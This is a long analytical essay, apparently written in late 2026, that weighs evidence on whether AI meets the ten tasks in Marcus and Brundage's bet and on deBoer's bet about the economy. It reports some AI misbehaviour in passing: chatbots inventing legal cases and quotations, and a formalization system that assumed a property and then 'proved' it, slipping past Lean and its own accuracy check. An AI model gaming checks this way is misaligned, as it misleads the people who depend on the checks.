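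*Pokémon* is a poor test of learning because models already know about it. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, pointed out at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair that they had read about the game in training. A model that knows where the next gym is may be remembering a guide. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* supports his point, reporting that the model that finished *Pokémon Red* scored only 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3.

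The game task is partly met (high confidence). AI can learn small unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, the part that looked hardest in March. But the task covers "almost any" game, and success on one narrow type can't show that AI would succeed on most others. The judges could take 30 commercial games released in the same month, give the AI and some ordinary players a few hours with each, and count the games in which the AI keeps up.

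### Chollet's test for AGI

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. This definition emphasizes learning more than the one used here.

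Chollet's criterion is appealing because nobody has to guess in advance which task requires general intelligence. If engineers solve one task with a narrow method, skeptics can propose another. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that all three of the organization's puzzle sets follow this plan, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each new set as a response to weaknesses that progress had exposed in the previous one.

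| Puzzle set | What the player does | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid | 5%, GPT-4o (2024) | 87.5%, a preview of o3 (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with more complicated rules | 3%, o3 (2025) | 91.25%, competition winner (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learns a small game without instructions | About 0.5%, best model (March 2026) | 81.2% in the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2; 100% with an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) |

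The first set of puzzles lasted about five years, until the preview of o3 scored 87.5%. The preview cost roughly $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, but not on the ones in the test. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

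He predicted that o3 would score below 30% on the second set, and it scored 3%. But *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the average person scored only 60%, so calling the tasks "easy for regular humans" was already generous. The best competition entry scored 24% in 2025. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI with no internet connection, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

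AI systems beat the third set in less than six months if results with the adapter count, but they have not quite beaten it in the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading model in that harness scores just over 80%, and that nobody has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for this set.

Narrow methods have worked on these puzzles too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model, trained only on data from the puzzles, that solved about 76% of the first set's public puzzles. Training and testing together took just over four hours on one chip. Such a model can't write a letter or play a card game, so a high score on the first set doesn't require general intelligence.

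Chollet's criterion has not been met, because people can still name easy tasks that are hard for AI, such as putting away the dishes. Even if physical tasks don't count, some of the ARC-AGI-3 games might be easier for a person with a notepad than for the leading models. The strongest evidence that the criterion has been met is that each new set of puzzles has lasted less time than the one before.

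It would also be hard to show that the criterion had been met. Nobody can prove that a certain kind of task is impossible to create, because designers who fail to create one may only have run out of ideas. A practical version would count the criterion as met if a well-funded team failed for a set period, such as two years, to find a task that nine in ten adults can do and the best AI can't.

ARC Prize's fourth set of tasks, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas, according to Faisal. If most people also find these tasks hard, the designers will have moved away from Chollet's criterion, perhaps because they could no longer find enough tasks that people find easy.

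Chollet also offered ARC-AGI-3 as a kind of warning sign, saying that any rapid improvement in scores would mean real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores improved rapidly within months. ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI, consistent with its earlier statement that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

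### Legal briefs and invented cases

The legal task requires an AI to write "cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases". Hallucinated cases drew wide attention in 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025, many involving people who represented themselves. The database proves that AI invents cases, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people filed briefs written with AI without trouble. The filers also used whatever chatbot they had and did not check the result, whereas the bet concerns what a well-built system could do.

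Invented cases are easier to prevent than most hallucinations. A program can look up every citation in a legal database and send the brief back if a case doesn't exist. This would cost far less than the bet's suggested $1 million of computing per task.

It is harder to stop an AI from misrepresenting a real case than from inventing one. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, and fined him $10,000. Most of the cases existed but did not contain the quoted words. Read literally, Marcus and Brundage's terms would allow fabricated quotations from real cases, since they rule out only hallucinated cases. A sensible judge of the bet would still say that such a brief was not cogent.

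Legal research tools that search a database have made mistakes of this kind. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading commercial tools in 2024 and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The count included answers that cited a real source for a claim the source did not support.

AI has done well against lawyers in later comparisons. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to four AI products and to a group of lawyers, who could use their normal research tools but not generative AI. The products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

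Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which 127 law students did six legal tasks with or without AI, and graders marked the work blind. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that searches legal sources, did not produce noticeably more hallucinations than students without AI. Students who used o1-preview, a general OpenAI model without that search, produced more. The trial shows how much the system around a model can affect its results, as the two harnesses did in the games.

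A newer test scores a legal assignment zero on its main measure if it contains a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI told IBTimes UK that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. The news report gives neither pass rate, so Astra's may still be low.

This task is probably met as worded, with moderate confidence. A good model with a citation checker can very likely produce a sound brief in which every case exists, and the criterion sets no required success rate. The evidence that such briefs are persuasive is thinner, because these comparisons used research questions and short assignments. If the bettors had written "reliably" here, as they did for novels, the verdict would be "partly met".

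### Ten thousand lines without a bug

For the programming task, an AI must "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert. Combining existing libraries doesn't count.

AI can write programs of this length. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler had about 100,000 lines, cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux operating system. The agents had no internet access and used only their programming language's standard library, so they were not just combining other people's code.

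The compiler still had bugs. It relied on an existing compiler for one step, and Carlini reported that new features and fixes often broke something that had worked before. Carlini, an expert, had also designed the tests and the way the agents worked together. How a compiler should behave is much better documented than what a shopkeeper wants from a program to manage her stock.

The July 2026 port of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, raises the same problem. AI rewrote Bun in the programming language Rust, and the code is far longer than 10,000 lines. But the old version already worked, so nearly everything the new one should do was already defined. The project also had a large set of existing tests and an expert supervisor. A port like this shows that AI can write a lot of working code when someone can check it automatically, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can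 find out what a non-expert wants.

Non-experts already build software by describing it, and the results are mixed. In 2025 employees of Replit examined 1,645 web applications that people had made with Lovable, a rival AI tool, and found that 170 exposed users' personal information to anyone who looked for it. The applications probably seemed fine to the people who had asked for them, because a non-expert can notice a broken button but can't see that a database is open to strangers.

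Code that passes its tests can still have bugs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had software maintainers review AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of a well-known benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, some for style and others because the code did not work properly or broke something else.

At OpenAI, agents are improving quickly but still fail often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks (measured by how long a person would take) that agents completed rose from 13% to 35%. Their success rate at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models was 25%. These tasks are part of a huge existing codebase, which makes them harder in some ways than starting fresh, but most are much shorter than writing 10,000 lines.

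Human programmers would fail this task too. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered code, and about 0.5 for Microsoft's released products at the time. At Microsoft's rate, 10,000 lines would contain five bugs on average, and the chance of having none would be less than 1%. To deliver 10,000 bug-free lines nine times out of ten, a programmer could leave only about one bug per 95,000 lines.

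A few teams have done this well. A 1996 article in *Fast Company* reported that the last three versions of the space shuttle's 420,000-line software had each contained one error. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. Both teams worked from extremely precise specifications. With only a plain description, the user may not know whether a behavior is a bug until she sees it.

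If "bug-free" is taken literally, the programming task is not met, with high confidence. If the judges accept code with no more bugs than a good professional would leave, it is partly met, because AI has built large working programs under expert supervision. The judges could make this second standard testable by having 20 non-experts each commission one program from the AI and another from a professional. After a month of normal use, independent engineers would count the bugs in both without knowing which was which.

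## Judging the 2027 tasks at the limit of human ability

Four tasks remain in Marcus and Brundage's bet. One is formalizing mathematical proofs, and the other three are the prize tasks (books, screenplays and scientific discoveries), of which Brundage needs at least one to win. When they announced the bet, one reader thought AI might manage the books and screenplays but that the discoveries sounded much harder. Two years later, AI is much closer to making the discoveries.

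### Books and screenplays

AI must write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" and "Oscar-caliber" screenplays, both with little or no human involvement.

An early contest matched AI against a novelist of roughly the right standing. In *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), Guillermo Marco and colleagues had GPT-4 and the Argentine writer Patricio Pron invent 30 titles each, then both write a short text for each of the 60. Critics and literary scholars made 5,400 assessments, and Pron won easily.

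In a larger study, the result depended heavily on who the readers were and how the AI was trained. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI models with writers from graduate creative-writing programs at imitating award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages without knowing who wrote them. The 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples. The 516 other readers, all college-educated, chose the AI passages as better written 50 to 62% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the readers with graduate training preferred the AI passages too.

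This result is impressive, but it is far from showing that AI can write a book good enough to win a Pulitzer. The human writers were skilled but not prizewinners, and they were imitating somebody else's style. A 90,000-word novel is also 200 times as long as the longest passage in the study. A reader can't tell from 450 words whether a character changes believably over thirty chapters, or whether the writer uses the same trick in all of them. Nobody seems to have published a blind comparison of whole AI books with prizewinning ones. The Japanese novelist Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize in 2024 for a novel that she said was about 5% ChatGPT text.

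A further problem is that some non-fiction depends on fieldwork an AI can't do. To write *Evicted*, which won a Pulitzer in 2017, the sociologist Matthew Desmond lived among poor tenants in Milwaukee. An AI might still write a fine history from digitized archives.

There is even less evidence about screenplays. Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at DeepMind asked 15 theater and film professionals to write scripts with Dramatron, a system built on a language model. They found it useful for ideas, but some called its output formulaic. In 2024 the director Peter Luisi filmed a script that he credited to ChatGPT, and a London cinema canceled the premiere after complaints from members of the public who had not seen the film. A fair test must therefore hide who wrote the script.

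Real prizes are unlikely to settle either task. In 2025 the Academy, which awards the Oscars, told its members to consider how far a human was at the heart of a film's creative authorship. One of Marcus and Brundage's readers suggested giving people unfamiliar books and asking which ones AI had written. An AI book would pass if it ended up among the award-winning human ones. But this tests whether a book seems human, and most books by humans are not Pulitzer-caliber. A better test would give former prize jurors an AI book, several recent finalists they had not read, and some competent books that no jury had picked. The AI would pass if the jurors usually ranked its book among the finalists.

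Even then, the result might depend on which jurors took part. In the study of imitated passages, agreement on writing quality was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among other readers, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each group's choices split evenly between the two passages, two trained readers would agree about 70% of the time and two other readers about 54%, compared with 50% by chance. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short stories in Spanish, also found that literary experts and enthusiasts judged differently, and recommended using both.

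Professional judges disagree as well. In 1974 the Pulitzer jury for fiction unanimously chose Thomas Pynchon's *Gravity's Rainbow*, but the board overruled it and gave no prize. In 2012 the jurors nominated three novels and the board could not agree on any of them. Marcus and Brundage's panel will have the same difficulty, and both bettors will care about the result. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and lawyers can look up a case, but no comparable check exists for whether a novel is great. Marcus would probably do better with a panel of critics and Brundage with one of ordinary readers.

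The panel must also decide what counts as human involvement. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of ten person-weeks of effort per task, which is much more than "little or no" involvement. Someone who reads a novel in ten hours could use that time to read 40 AI novels and submit the best one. That person would have done an important part of an editor's job, even though the AI wrote every word. A sensible rule would let people spend the ten person-weeks building the system but leave the choice of which book to submit to the AI.

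We have high confidence that AI has not met the book task, mainly because nobody has shown that it can match skilled writers over a whole book. The best evidence to the contrary is that trained readers have preferred some short AI passages to those of skilled writers. We have only moderate confidence that AI has not met the screenplay task, because so few people have tested it properly.

### Claims of Nobel-caliber discovery

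For the discovery task, AI must make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", again with little or no human involvement. The strongest candidates are in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. Marcus could argue that a proof isn't a scientific discovery, though it would be odd to reject a result only because its field has no Nobel Prize.

The Millennium Prize Problems are a good substitute for a Nobel. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of them in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and people had solved only one before 2026. One problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so if it happened in the equations, they would fail to describe real fluids.

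OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that the equations can break down. A group of about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found a vortex that gets thinner and faster without limit while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force. The agents needed about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the proof into code that a computer could check.

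OpenAI's staff chose the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They told some groups of agents to look for a breakdown and others to prove that none could happen. When about 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity, the staff gave that solution to the other agents and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. The staff did the work of a research director, which can make a large difference when done well, but by OpenAI's account no human supplied the mathematics.

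The rumor was about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had solved the version of the viscosity-free problem that includes an outside force, after almost a year of work in which they used AI heavily. OpenAI, which made some of that AI, denied that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. If it did, the machine had more human help than the description of the 88 hours suggests.

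Mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the computer-checked version did not match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes. Hansen thought the code did solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs. The mismatch casts little doubt on the theorem, but people who struggle through the paper may be reading a proof that no computer has checked.

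Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* cites an estimate by OpenAI researchers that running the agents behind the solution cost millions of dollars, more than the $1 million limit the bet suggests for computing. But a similar result may be much cheaper by the end of 2027.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, though people chose what to publish. Many came with computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even a large number of correct but ordinary results would not meet the criterion, which requires Nobel-caliber discovery.

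Later that month OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. If the disproof is confirmed, it may fit the words "paradigm-shifting" better than the Navier–Stokes result, because researchers had built on the assumption for years. OpenAI also claimed to have proved part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. Judges can't give credit for that claim without reading the 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI kept private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

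The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The work took around six weeks, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*. Alpöge chose the approach, starting from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

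A day later, the organizations behind the Lean language and its main library certified both the proof, which is written in Lean, and the statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof has about 17 million lines. It is probably a greater mathematical achievement than the Navier–Stokes proof, but it is weaker evidence for the bet because a leading mathematician directed the work for weeks. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked this claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

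AI's record on smaller problems shows why such claims need careful checking. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, objected that GPT-5 had only found published solutions. His site marks a problem "open" if he hasn't seen a solution. Three months later, AI solved Erdős problem 728 with very little help, according to the mathematician Terence Tao. But few mathematicians had worked on it, so the result was far from Nobel-caliber.

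AI has done less outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a Copenhagen group replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic itself said only that Claude "helped", which falls short of working with little or no human involvement. It is unclear from the two accounts how much Claude worked out by itself.

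The discovery task, which requires the discovery itself to shift a paradigm, is partly met (moderate confidence). The best evidence for this is the Navier–Stokes proof, in which AI solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics in days with only general direction. The best evidence against is that nobody yet understands the proof well enough for it to change how scientists think about fluids. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster called the result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", but he meant that it would change how people think about machines doing mathematics, not about fluids.

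### Why recognition comes late

Scientists often need years to tell an important discovery from an interesting one. Peyton Rous showed in 1911 that a virus could cause cancer in chickens, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1966. Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964 and won in 2013, after physicists had detected it. Two developers of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, received a share of the chemistry prize unusually quickly, four years after its breakthrough.

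Mathematicians can check a result sooner, but recognition still takes time. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent about a year repairing it. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Institute considers a solution for its prize only if mathematicians generally accept it and at least two years have passed since publication. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day it was announced, the institute could not consider it before November 2028.

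The panel can take months to decide, but not decades, so if AI makes a discovery in November 2027, the judges will have to estimate its importance when it is only a few months old. They may miss a great discovery that looks minor at first, or be impressed by a result that nobody cares about ten years later. They are also likely to favor mathematics, because a computer can check a proof in a day, while a new theory of what causes Alzheimer's disease would need years of experiments and trials. This helps Brundage if the panel accepts mathematics as science and hurts him badly if it doesn't.

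The fairest way to judge an AI's discovery would be to ask scientists who regularly nominate people for major prizes whether they would nominate a human for the same discovery. Their answer wouldn't depend on whether a prize committee has made a decision or would consider a machine.

### How a computer checks a proof

To formalize a proof is to rewrite it from ordinary mathematical prose into a language that a computer can check step by step. The program that checks it is a proof assistant, and Lean is the most widely used in this debate. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

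```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem and states that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* for any two natural numbers *a* and *b*. The second line proves it by citing a result already in Lean's library. Lean checks that the result proves the statement. If someone changed both plus signs to minus signs, Lean would reject the proof, because 5 − 3 does not equal 3 − 5.

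But Lean can't check whether the statement is the one a mathematician had in mind. If someone mistakenly typed *a* + *b* = *a* + *b*, they could easily prove it and Lean would accept the proof, although the statement doesn't change the order of *a* and *b*. A person therefore has to read the statement even when Lean has checked every step of the proof.

Lean itself can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reveals a bug that made several versions of Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of a theorem that took Wiles years to prove. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but it is a good reason to run important proofs through more than one checker, as reviewers did with the Riemann proof.

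### Translating other people's proofs

The bet requires AI to "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and convert them into formal proofs, so it has to follow somebody else's reasoning. Many of AI's formal proofs do not show that it can do this. In July 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had written Lean proofs for five of the six problems from that year's mathematical olympiad, but the system was free to use any argument that worked. The Lean code for Navier–Stokes seems to prove the right theorem, but it would fail as a translation of OpenAI's paper because it contains a different proof.

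AI has quickly become better at translating mathematicians' proofs into a form that computers can check. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. reported that its AI system Gauss had formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a given number. With expert guidance, Gauss took three weeks to finish a project that mathematicians had worked on for about 18 months.

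Less than a year later, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, following a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which. Tianyi Peng, who ran the project, gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, called Claude's formalization an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

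Fermat's Last Theorem is much harder than anything the bet's mathematics clause requires, since the clause covers only proofs whose background is mostly in formal libraries already. But Anthropic chose this theorem and could try again when an attempt failed, so success on this one famous proof doesn't show that AI would succeed on 20 that somebody else picked.

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the bet. It describes a system that takes the PDF of a research paper, lists its definitions and theorems, and uses agents to translate them and prove the theorems. In a test on 20 papers, all 20 translations compiled with no steps left unproved, which appears to be the perfect score the bet requires.

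Four experts then compared the code with the papers, with two reading each paper. Of 494 definitions, theorems and other items, 473 (95.7%) matched. The 21 errors were spread over seven papers, so only 13 of the 20 translations were completely faithful. In one case, the paper remarks that a certain process settles down to a solution if a certain property holds. The system assumed the property and then "proved" it. Lean accepted this because a statement follows from itself, and the system's own accuracy check also missed the problem.

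If the system gets 65% of papers entirely right, its chance of getting 20 in a row right is about one in 5,500. It would have to cut its error rate from 4.3% per item to about 0.14%, a thirtyfold improvement, to have an even chance of getting all 494 items right. These estimates assume that errors are independent and that a single wrong item makes a paper fail. Judges who cared only about each paper's main theorem would be easier to satisfy.

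The 20 papers also came from one field, mathematical optimization, but the bet requires papers from different areas. Bai and colleagues first built a library of background results, partly by having AI formalize a textbook. This may go beyond the extra reading the bet allows.

On the other hand, Bai and colleagues did not use the best AI available. Their system used about 2.2 billion tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) across all 20 papers, which would cost $22,000 even at $10 per million tokens, far below the bet's $1 million. People also repaired all the errors they found, after which the experts knew of no remaining mismatches. Unlike the prize tasks, this one has no clause about human involvement, so Brundage could argue that a few weeks of human correction are within the limit of ten person-weeks. Marcus could reply that the AI has not done the task if people must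 find its mistakes. Marcus's reading seems closer to the purpose of the test.

The formalization task is partly met (high confidence). AI can formalize some very difficult proofs, but no one has yet shown that it can formalize 20 out of 20 from different fields without changing what any of them claims. Of the four tasks at the limit of human ability, AI is most likely to complete this one by the end of 2027, because the remaining errors are specific and researchers can measure whether they are becoming rarer.

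### All ten tasks together

| Task | Result in December 2026 | What AI would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Partly met | That it understands full-length films about as well as ordinary viewers |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Partly met | That it makes no more mistakes than ordinary readers |
| Write biographies and obituaries | Partly met | That its prose is as good as the *New York Times*' |
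| Learn almost any new video game | Partly met | That it can learn commercial games, including fast and three-dimensional ones |
| Write legal briefs without invented cases | Probably met | Nothing more, unless the judges require it to succeed reliably |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Not met | Programs with no bugs, or no more than a professional's if the judges are lenient |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Not met | Whole books, fiction and non-fiction, that jurors rank with finalists |
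| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not met | The same for screenplays |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | Partly met | A discovery that changes its field, with less human direction |
| Formalize arbitrary proofs | Partly met | Faithful translations of 20 papers out of 20, from different fields |

On these verdicts, AI has probably done one of the ten tasks, which is close to Marcus's count of "approximately zero". But it has partly done six others, and better AI or a lenient panel could turn several of those into successes.

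If AI still can't write prize-caliber books or screenplays at the end of 2027, Brundage wins only if it can do all eight other tasks. If AI had a 90% chance of succeeding at each, and the tasks were independent, he would win 43% of the time. He needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, which, still assuming independence, would require a chance of almost 99% on each task. A single breakthrough that improved AI at everything would help him, because AI would then tend to succeed at the tasks together.

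Brundage is therefore most likely to win if AI becomes reliable at the film, novel, obituary and game tasks, completes the 20 proofs, and makes at least one more discovery with little human help. He also needs judges who don't take "bug-free" literally. Unless they count mathematics as science, he needs a great discovery in another field too. If AI wrote an Oscar-caliber screenplay, he could still win without one of the other tasks, most likely the code.

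Marcus can win even if AI keeps improving. If AI still can't write the books and screenplays, the judges need to reject only one more task for him to win. The coding task is the easiest to reject, since even good programmers leave bugs.

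## Bets on jobs and markets instead of tasks

Some skeptics think tasks are the wrong thing to bet on, because AI could do all ten of Marcus and Brundage's tasks and still change very little about how most people work. Hardly anyone lost a job because Deep Blue won at chess. One of these skeptics, zeshen, expects models to beat benchmarks faster than even optimists predict, while the benchmarks become "increasingly disconnected from reality" (*zeshen's Shortform*).

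The essayist Freddie deBoer wants evidence from the economy instead. In February 2026, he wrote in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that he would take extreme claims about AI's consequences seriously once somebody could show him those consequences. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer as saying that he chose economic measures because they are more or less objective, whereas AGI has no scientific definition, so people can keep changing what counts as AGI. The government calculates the unemployment rate every month by a published method, which leaves less room for disagreement than judging whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

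### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

DeBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander, who had won the bet on AI pictures, that the American economy would remain "normal" for three years. The stake was $5,000, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held on 14 February 2029.

The table compares each condition with a rounded value from around the time he made the offer. The values for pay, income and inequality are mostly from 2024. The last column gives April 2026 forecasts from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, where people trade with play money. BLS is the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

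| Measure | DeBoer's condition | Starting value | Forecast that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 18% or lower | 4.3% | 89% |
| Labor force participation, ages 25–54 | 68% or higher | 84% | 87% |
| Jobs in any single BLS occupational category | No loss of 50% or more | — | 71% |
| GDP after inflation | Between 30% below and 35% above February 2026 | Growing about 2% a year | 86% |
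| Nonfarm labor productivity growth | No more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 2.7% in 2025 | 78% |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% below and 225% above February 2026 | About 6,800 | 87% |
| Consumer price inflation, three-year average | Between −2% and 18% a year | 2 to 3% | 89% |
| Median profit margin of the Fortune 500 | Between 2% and 35% | — | 88% |
| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500's value | 65% or lower | Under 30% | 91% |
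| Professional and business services jobs | No fall of more than 35% | Over 22 million | 87% |
| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined | No fall of more than 45% | Roughly 5 million | 85% |
| Median wage in computer and mathematical occupations, after inflation | No fall of more than 60% | About $105,000 | 92% |
| Extra earnings of people with a bachelor's degree over those with only high school | 30% or higher | About 65% | 87% |
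| Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 is one person having everything) | Below 0.60 | 0.49 | 92% |
| Top 1%'s share of income | Below 35% | 15 to 20%, depending on the estimate | 85% |
| Top 0.1%'s share of wealth | Below 30% | About 14% | 87% |
| Median household income relative to the mean | No fall of more than 40% | Median about 70% of the mean | 89% |

Most of these limits are far from current levels. For unemployment to pass 18%, about 23 million more Americans would have to be out of work. To break its limits, GDP would have to grow by more than 10% a year or shrink by more than it did in the Great Depression. The S&P 500 would have to gain 48% a year or fall further than it did in the financial crisis of 2007–09. A typical programmer's pay would have to drop to about $42,000 in today's money.

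The productivity limit is closer. Reaching it would take productivity growth of 6.3% a year for three years, a little more than twice the 2.7% reported for 2025 in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer. Growth averaged 1.4% a year over the previous decade.

DeBoer set the limits so wide because he didn't want to lose over a disaster that had nothing to do with AI. A comment under Kling's post, evidently by deBoer, points out that the pandemic had pushed unemployment to about 15%. But the limits also let him win in a world few people would call normal. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment could reach 17%, within Amodei's range, and deBoer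 would still win if the other conditions held.

DeBoer's condition on occupational categories has the opposite problem. The BLS sorts jobs into 22 broad groups, such as healthcare support, and roughly 800 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. DeBoer didn't say which he meant. If each category has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years, for whatever reason, the chance that at least one does is about 2% for the broad groups and 55% for the detailed occupations. Kling thought deBoer had been rash to include this condition, and zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

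Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, and traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him 61% in late February. If the 17 conditions were independent, the separate forecasts would imply only about an 8% chance that all of them would hold. The traders evidently thought the same upheaval would make many of the conditions fail at once.

Official statistics also come out late. The Census Bureau publishes its Gini coefficient each September for the year before, so the newest figure on 14 February 2029 will be for 2027. The main BLS survey of occupations pools three years of responses, which would hide part of a sudden collapse. DeBoer's terms don't specify whether to use the latest published figure or wait for the one that covers the deadline.

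### Alexander's answer

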